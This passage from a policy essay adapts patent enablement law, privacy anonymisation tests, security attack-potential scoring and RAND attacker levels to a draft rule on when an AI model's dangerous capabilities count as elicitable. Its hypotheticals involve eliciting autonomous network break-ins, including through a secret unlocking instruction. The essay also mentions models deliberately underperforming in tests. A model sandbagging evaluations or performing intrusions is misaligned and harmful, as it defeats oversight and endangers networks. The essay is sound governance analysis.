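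The study measures how fully judges explain themselves, not whether two judges would decide the same case alike. Golden suspects that lawyers are partly responsible for judges' silence. The two sides often agree on the level of skill, or tell the court that their disagreement makes no difference. Trial time is limited, and documents written before the dispute tend to be more persuasive than experts hired for it. Golden also doubts that a precise definition helps much. If the skilled person is defined as having a degree in mechanical engineering and four years' experience designing ploughs, a judge without that background still doesn't know what such a person can do.

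In *How Courts Adjudicate Patent Definiteness and Disclosure*, Allison and Ouellette (2016) coded 1,144 American cases from 1982 to 2012 on enablement and two related requirements, rating the strength of each decision on a five-level scale. They found some significant differences between technologies and industries, but fewer than commonly expected. This is mildly reassuring, because the law is meant to apply one standard to every field. But judges could still differ widely within a field, and the data end eleven years before the Supreme Court's ruling in *Amgen*.

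### Four juries and one surviving verdict

Amgen's case shows how long the answer can stay in doubt. According to RPX's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Enablement Standard*, a first jury upheld the patents, but the Federal Circuit found errors in the evidence rulings and jury instructions and ordered a new trial. A second jury reached the same conclusion. The trial judge then overrode the jury and held the claims invalid, and the Federal Circuit agreed, as Goodwin's *Supreme Court Affirms Amgen Patents’ Invalidity in Closely Watched Enablement Case* (2023) recounts. Two more recent cases also went back and forth:

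| Trial | Jury | Trial judge | Federal Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amgen*, first trial | For the patent owner | Let the verdict stand | Ordered a new trial |
| *Amgen*, second trial | For the patent owner | Overrode the jury | Agreed with the judge |
| *Wyeth* | For the patent owner | Overrode the jury | Agreed with the judge |
| *Teva* | For the patent owner | Overrode the jury | Agreed with the jury |

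The patent owner won all four jury trials, but only Teva kept its verdict. Lay jurors and judges seem to apply the standard differently, which is a reason to keep juries out of disputes over capability thresholds. However, four appealed trials are not a fair sample, and a judge who overrides a jury may be correcting a plain mistake.

Other rulings since *Amgen* have gone both ways. Chambers' *Life Sciences and Pharma IP Litigation 2025* (2025) reports that in *Supernus v. Torrent* (2024), a trial judge upheld claims to a slow-release drug, partly because of expert testimony that adjusting the coating was routine. In *US Synthetic v. ITC* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld a claim to a diamond drilling material, which the patent defined by its structure, dimensions and magnetic properties, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Patent owners lost in *Brita v. ITC* (2025) and *OssiFi-Mab v.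 Amgen* (2026).

Lawyers who defend the system can reply that decided cases make the standard less vague. Knobbe Martens' *Well Known Genus Novel Method* finds that in recent cases courts have generally struck down claims to a broad class defined by what its members do, but have been more lenient towards claims to a new use of a well-known class. A single specialised court hears American patent appeals, and the USPTO manual collects rulings that went each way for examiners to compare. Parties also tend to settle when the answer is clear, so the published cases make the law look less certain than it is.

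This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the pattern took about three years to emerge, and lawyers found it by explaining results they already knew. The manual warns examiners not to rely on its summaries of biological and chemical cases without reading the decisions carefully. Holbrook and Janis complain that in *Amgen* itself the Supreme Court barely mentioned the skilled person, although the dispute was largely about what that person could do.

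Premise 6 therefore has only modest support from patent law. A tribunal for AI models might do better if a regulator wrote one detailed description of the reference elicitor for all cases. Holbrook and Janis suggest that the patent office, rather than the courts, develop a similar description for patents. Golden is sympathetic, though courts would not have to follow the office's description.

### Who should bear the burden for an AI model

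A patent application that leaves out an essential step may fail, so inventors have a reason to record what worked and explain how to repeat it. A developer facing a capability threshold has the opposite incentive, because it gains if the capability looks hard to elicit. Its staff have little reason to give testers the best harness, or to make one more attempt that might succeed.

Copying patent law's rule for court challenges would strengthen this incentive. A regulator would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the reference elicitor could succeed, while the developer controlled the model and most of the records. Courts presume that a patent is valid because an examiner has already reviewed it, but a new model may have had no review outside the company.

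The examiner's rule is a better model than making the developer prove everything from the start. That would be too harsh, because the developer would have to rule out every method of eliciting every listed capability. Under the examiner's rule, a regulator would first give a specific reason for concern, such as partial success in a test, success with a comparable model, or a newly published technique. The developer would then have to show that the reference elicitor would fail within the effort limit, and would lose if it had kept no records.

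The certainty a tribunal needs before restricting a model depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly clearing a model does *K* times as much harm as wrongly restricting it, the tribunal minimizes expected harm by restricting the model whenever the probability that the capability is within reach exceeds 1/(1 + *K*). This threshold is 50%, the preponderance standard, when the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 10% when wrongly clearing a model is nine times as harmful. If "clear and convincing" means about 75%, that standard makes sense only when wrongly restricting a model is three times as harmful as wrongly clearing it, which is hard to believe for the most severe capabilities. For fines, however, the regulator should bear the burden of proof throughout.

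The same arithmetic shows the value of independent repetition. Suppose the tribunal starts with a 50% probability that a capability is within reach, and a competent team would miss such a capability 30% of the time. One team's failure lowers the probability to about 23%, and a second, independent failure lowers it to about 8%. At a cutoff of 10%, it would therefore take two failed tests to clear the model. The second failure would count for less if both teams used the same harness or made the same wrong assumption, because their tests would not be independent.

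### Records that could prove a failed test

Patent disputes suggest what the developer should have to keep:

| Record | Parallel in patent law | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Every run, including failures and ungraded outputs | Wands declared all his fusions and his untested cell lines | Selective reporting |
| The number of attempts behind each result | The board gave Wands's eleventh fusion little weight because he did not say how many cell lines he had screened | Results without a denominator |
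| Hours, computing budget and each tester's experience | *Brandstadter* | Bare claims that elicitation is easy or hard |
| Contact between the testers and the developer | *Brown* | Undisclosed hints or steering |
| A repeat by a separate team | Wands repeated the full procedure | One team's bad luck or poor technique |

Wands said that he disclosed the frozen cell lines because patent rules require applicants to hand over all relevant data, even data that may hurt their case. A threshold should come with the same duty. The duty would be easier to meet than in a laboratory, because a harness can save every prompt, output and expense automatically. But patent law is meant to make findings public, whereas the log of a successful test may be a set of instructions for causing harm. The tribunal would have to examine such logs in private, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether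 its rulings are consistent.

Another problem is that patent litigation is slow. The Supreme Court ruled in *Amgen* nearly nine years after the patents issued. Wyeth sued AstraZeneca in 2021 and lost its appeal in 2026, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Federal Circuit Affirms Invalidity of Cancer Treatment Patents for Lack of Enablement* (2026). A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a five-year dispute can still matter to both sides. But a leading AI model may have a successor within months, and most users would have moved on by the time of a final judgment.

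The first decision would therefore have to come from a specialist body that can rule within weeks, with restrictions on the model in the meantime. Courts could review its decisions later. A court's findings about a particular model would soon be out of date, but its ruling on what counts as one attempt, or on which records a developer must keep, could remain useful for years.

### Real people in place of the skilled person

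A regulator can sometimes recruit a skilled person, so a tribunal does not always have to imagine one. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited such people for the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964 and tested whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from public information. Three young physicists took part in all, each with a new doctorate and no experience of weapons. They had no access to secret material. When they wanted to test part of the design, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory's specialists told them what the result would have been.

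The physicists chose an implosion bomb, the harder of the two basic designs. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work over two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently judged credible, though the many deletions in the public version of the report leave this judgment uncertain.

These physicists were close to patent law's skilled person because they had ordinary professional training, the published literature and normal technical support. But in *White v. Vega*, an American court called one to two man-years of programming "clearly unreasonable". By that measure, the bomb design would have taken undue experimentation, although it was plainly within reach of a government able to pay a few physicists for two and a half years. An effort limit for weapons capabilities therefore cannot use amounts of work from patent cases. The experiment also involved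 only one team, so it gives no failure rate, and the team designed a bomb on paper but did not build one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled a way of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The investigators registered their plan in advance and did not know who was in which group.

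| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis of the combined data estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range for that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped considerably or hindered slightly.

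The result for the whole workflow is even less certain, because only four people with AI and five without completed it. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters or almost tripling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. A tribunal that put the burden of proof on the regulator would probably conclude that this trial had not shown a significant benefit, but the same data would not be enough for a developer who had to rule out a large one.

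The novices also wrote their own prompts, so the trial tested the reference user more than the reference elicitor. Its results appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended and do not cover later models. Trials like this are too slow and expensive to run before every release. A regulator could instead run one occasionally, give the same models the usual cheaper tests, and check how well those tests predict what people achieve in a laboratory.

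## A draft threshold clause with numerical limits on effort

A specialist body that has to rule on a model within weeks needs firmer guidance about effort than patent judges have. Patent cases mention hours and months of work, but American courts have never turned those figures into a limit. Privacy law and security certification both describe an attacker and the effort that attacker would make, and the research organisation RAND has done the same for thieves of AI models. All three are more specific than the Wands factors about who is trying, and security certification and RAND also use numbers.

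### The motivated intruder

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. Anyone who publishes a dataset as anonymous therefore has to judge whether somebody could work out who is in it. Netflix misjudged this in 2006, when it released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers. Researchers compared the ratings with a public film database and identified the records of known users.

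Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, which also forms part of UK law, whether a person is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. Cost, time and available technology count, as do technological developments. In *Breyer* (2016), according to Research Live (2022), the EU's Court of Justice treated the risk of identification as insignificant if it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour, or if the law prohibited it. A threshold for AI models could borrow the test of disproportionate effort but not that of legal prohibition, because attackers break the law anyway.

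The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, defines the effort by describing the person who would make it. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* requires publishers to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and knows how to make enquiries. The tribunal that hears appeals about information rights uses the same test. Publishers may ignore purely theoretical chances of identification, much as a threshold should ignore capabilities that are merely possible.

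The Wands factors do not mention motive, which the motivated intruder has by definition. The intruder test also allows for changes in circumstances. In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority answers a researcher's yearly request for statistics three times and refuses the fourth. By then fewer people are taking part in the programme, a well-known event has given outsiders a reason to identify the participants, and more information about them is public. The ICO wants particular care before data is released publicly because the release cannot be undone, which is also true of releasing a model's weights.

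But the ICO gives no figure for time or money, and the intruder's assumed abilities have changed. The Data Brief's *De-anonymisation* (2021) described someone with everyday tools and no special hacking skill. The ICO's current guidance, which RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* dates to March 2025, adds AI chatbots to the intruder's sources. For valuable data, it also recommends considering intruders who have specialist knowledge or equipment and may commit crimes. A publisher and a regulator could easily imagine intruders with different abilities. Even the more capable intruder is a poor guide to how long a team of engineers might work on a model.

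### Points for an attack

Security certification uses numbers. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, a laboratory attacks a product and scores how hard each successful attack was. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls this score the attack potential and adds it up from five factors:

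| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Access (window of opportunity) | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: the attack is impossible |
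| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several bespoke kinds: 9 |

A total of 0–9 points means an attacker with "Basic" potential could succeed. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A product certified to withstand attackers of High potential fails if an attack rated at 21 points succeeds.

Suppose that getting a dangerous capability out of an open-weight model takes 18 person-months of work by experts in two fields. They rely on public information and rent a moderate amount of extra computing, which counts as specialised equipment. The score depends on how many people share the work:

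| Factor | Three people for six months | Eighteen people for one month |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 29 (Beyond High) | 16 (Moderate) |

The table measures calendar time but not the number of people or their wages. This is a serious gap for a threshold on AI models, because much elicitation work can run in parallel.

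The scores look more exact than they are. The methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose points between those listed. In its own worked example, a terminal accepts a code of four to six different digits, excluding runs such as 76543. The weakest codes have four digits, which allows 5,026 possibilities. An attacker who can try 60 an hour will need about 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack one point, all of it for elapsed time. But it also describes the attacker's access as "easy", which is worth another point and is defined as less than a day of access. By that definition, 42 hours would be "moderate" and add four points. Careful evaluators could therefore reach a total of 1, 2 or 5. All three fall in the lowest band here, but a difference of four points could change the rating of an attack that scored close to a boundary.

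Even so, the table settles several things that the Wands factors leave open. It assigns each factor a weight, and both sides can check the result that the total produces. It also sets how much the tester must have read for each level of certification. Evaluators at the lower levels need to know the regular bulletins about security flaws, but they don't have to search conference papers or university theses until the higher levels. Patent law's skilled person, by contrast, knows every obscure thesis in the field when a court judges obviousness. But the table gives little guidance on reliability. Its basic model leaves out attacks that depend on an unlikely stroke of luck, though an evaluator may adjust a rating for them. The table also relies on the word "undue", as patent law does, since it defines "specialised" equipment as whatever an attacker can acquire "without undue effort".

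For smartcards, laboratories score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) adds the two scores because finding and repeating together make up the complete attack. In a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, less than a day's work scores one point for finding the attack and three for repeating it. The score for finding an attack roughly corresponds to the question of obviousness in patent law, and the score for repeating it to the question of enablement.

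Nobody has finished a version of the table for AI. BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, a proposal for a new international standard, states that the general table cannot be applied to deep learning without changes or extra guidance. It suggests refining the factors to account for the computing time an attack needs, the number of queries to the model, and whether the attacker can see inside the model. ISO's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology* lists the standard as a working draft. The standard covers image recognition and would score attempts to fool a model, such as putting a sticker on a stop sign so that a car misreads it, but not attempts to draw out what a model can do.

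### RAND's five attackers

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) examines how to protect a model's weights from theft. It sorts attackers into five levels, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. The top level is comparable to about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art. They spend years on a single operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure.

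This describes people, money and time together, which neither the motivated intruder test nor the attack-potential table does. It also allows for attackers who know more than anyone has published. Under the Wands factors, a court would have to work out each of these from evidence about the field.

The levels describe an attacker, not a task, so they cannot show whether a particular capability is hard to elicit. They are also meant for theft, and someone with a talent for bribing employees or breaking into buildings may be no better than anyone else at fine-tuning. RAND also leaves the choice of attacker to others. Its later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which again uses five levels, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning that it sets out the protection needed against whichever attacker is chosen.

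The levels can help check that choice. If a developer protects its weights only against criminals, a state could steal them and do its own elicitation, so a threshold for that model should assume a state's skill and budget. A developer with stronger security has a better argument for a weaker reference elicitor.

### A number that either side can challenge

A fixed limit on effort would be easy to apply but also easy to exploit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) shows how developers could stay under limits on training compute by moving some of the work to fine-tuning or to when the model is run. For a 2023 American reporting rule, the paper recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, but any such limit gives people a reason to stop just below it.

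The EU's AI Act uses a softer numerical limit, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can change the figure as technology develops. With a presumption, everyone knows their starting position. If the parties can also rebut it with evidence, a developer gains less by stopping just short of the threshold. A rebuttable presumption therefore suits thresholds that are "good, not perfect", as Raman and colleagues put it.

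The clause below combines such a presumption with a list of factors like the one in *Wands*. It is an illustration and does not come from any law, policy or proposal. It covers a single capability, breaking into a well-defended company network without human help during the attack.

1. *Duty.* A developer must add the required safeguards to a model once the capability is within reach of the reference team.
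2. *Team.* The team consists of six people, as able as the best criminal group likely to try. They have professional skill in machine learning and network intrusion, know everything published on both, can combine published methods in new ways, and use the best AI assistants on sale.
3. *Date.* The team knows what is public on the day of the decision. In a case about a fine, it knows only what was public on the day the developer released the model.
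4. *Access.* The team may prompt, fine-tune and inspect the model, and may use any harness that the public can obtain.
5. *Success.* The team succeeds if it finds a set-up in which the model completes at least half of its attempted break-ins on test networks.
6. *Effort.* The tribunal presumes that the capability is within reach if the team has at least an even chance of success with six person-months of work and $250,000 of computing. Otherwise it presumes the opposite. The work includes the search for a method until that method becomes public. If others could copy the set-up, the tribunal considers the chance that at least one of ten such teams would succeed. If the developer publishes the weights or plans to, the limits on work and computing are four times as high.
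7. *Factors.* Either side may rebut the presumption with evidence about published guidance, successes with similar models, how easily the team can check its results, what it learns from each failure, and whether the model underperforms on purpose. Unpredictability alone never counts in the developer's favour.
8. *Burden.* The regulator must first give a specific reason for concern. The developer must then show, from complete test records, that the capability is probably out of reach. In a case about a fine, the regulator must prove its whole case.

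The figures are placeholders and could not have come from any patent case. Six people can do six person-months of work in one month, which keeps a full test reasonably short. An average cybersecurity run cost AISI $10, and at that price $250,000 pays for 25,000 runs. A success rate of one half is high enough for a live attack, in which each failure may alert the defenders. The higher limit for published weights would allow for two years of progress if the cost of elicitation halved each year.

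A drafter worried about states would have to raise the limit of six person-months as well as change the description of the team, because the 1,000 people at RAND's top level would use up that limit in about an hour. A biological threshold would also need a higher limit, since the physicists at Livermore spent three person-years on their bomb design.

The amount of elicitation that a fixed sum in dollars can buy changes over time. RAND reports that, among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That figure concerns training, so it is uncertain whether elicitation would follow the same trend. If it did, $250,000 would buy as much in two years as $2 million buys today, and the clause would become stricter without an amendment. That is probably right for a duty to add safeguards, because attackers'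 money would also buy more.

### A public harness and two days

In the first hypothetical, a company offers a model through its own website. Two outside engineers download a public harness, spend two days adapting it and pay $3,000 for computing. The model then completes 14 of 20 attempted break-ins on test networks.

The capability is within reach because the published harness reduced the work to four person-days, about 3% of the limit. The engineers were no better than the reference team, so their success is good evidence that the team would succeed too. The regulator has a specific reason for concern, and the developer has no record that could outweigh it.

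Two careful tribunals could still disagree about the test networks. If the networks lacked the monitoring that a well-defended company would have, 14 successes might show only that the model can break into weak targets. One tribunal might accept the networks as representative, while another might want a second round of tests on better-defended ones.

They could also disagree about the success rate. Fourteen successes in 20 runs is a rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the true rate could be slightly below the required 50%. Under paragraph 8 that doubt should not help the developer, which has to show that the capability is probably out of reach. The doubt would matter more in a case about a fine. Another 80 runs at a similar cost per run would probably remove it for less than $12,000.

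### Eighteen person-months of new training methods

A second company also keeps its model on its own computers. Outside testers have failed to get it to carry out a complete break-in. Six of the company's own researchers succeed after working for three months on new, unpublished ways of training the model.

The capability is out of reach for now, because the work took three times the limit. Ten teams working separately could not get around the limit, because each would have to stop after six person-months even though their combined allowance would be 60. The researchers' success is also weaker evidence than the outside engineers' in the first case, because the researchers know the model better than the reference team would.

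A tribunal would find it hardest to decide how much of the 18 person-months to count. In *Wands*, the court ignored early failures caused by the inventors' inexperience with a technique already known in the field. Suppose the company's researchers spent 13 person-months on ideas that any reader of the literature would have skipped. The reference team would then need only five, and the opposite presumption would apply. Another tribunal might regard the same failures as an ordinary part of finding a new method. The company's daily records would help, but a tribunal could not tell from them which mistakes another team would have avoided.

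AI assistants create a similar difficulty. If they could do two-thirds of the work, the staff time would fall to exactly six person-months, and the verdict would depend on whether the computing cost of running them stayed below $250,000. A tribunal would have to estimate this from the assistants on sale at the time of the hearing.

If the company published the weights, the limits would rise to 24 person-months and $1 million. The 18 person-months would then fall within them, and if the computing cost did too, the verdict would reverse without any new evidence about the model. In *White v. Vega*, the court called one and a half to two man-years of programming clearly unreasonable. The clause would treat 18 person-months as too much, as that court did, only while the company holds the weights. Its limits are higher for published weights because the company could not add safeguards to the copies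 later.

### One unpublished instruction

The third model also runs on its maker's computers. It fails at nearly every break-in unless someone gives it one particular instruction of about 20 words, and with that instruction it succeeds in nine attempts out of ten. A tester at the company found the wording, and nobody outside the company knows it.

Typing the instruction takes seconds, but under paragraph 6 the effort of searching for the wording also counts until the wording becomes public. The tribunal must therefore estimate how likely the reference team is to find it. Suppose the regulator hires five separate teams, gives each the full allowance and does not tell them what the company's tester found. One team finds a wording that works.

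On that evidence, a single team has a 20% chance of success, well below the even chance that the clause normally requires. But anyone can copy an instruction, so the clause considers the chance that at least one of ten teams succeeds. If each team has a 20% chance, that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the capability is within reach. Without the ten-team rule, the model would stay below the threshold until someone posted the instruction online, and the company would then have to add safeguards after attackers already had it.

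This verdict is the least secure of the three. The ten-team rule requires a success rate of only about 6.7% per team, while one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 72%. A tribunal could reasonably look at how the successful team found the wording. One success is persuasive if the team used a standard search method that would work again, but another tribunal might find for the company if someone typed the right words by accident.

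More testing would not easily settle the matter. Even if every team had failed to find the instruction, a tribunal would need results from 44 teams to rule out a success rate of 6.7% with 95% confidence. It would have to rely instead on the factors in paragraph 7, such as whether similar wordings had worked on comparable models.

Tribunals could also disagree about the word "public". Suppose the instruction appears in a private forum with 200 members, some of them criminals. One tribunal might hold that the instruction is not public, because an ordinary reader could not find it, and still count the search. Another might hold that the clause exists to guard against criminals, who now have the instruction, and count only the seconds it takes to type.
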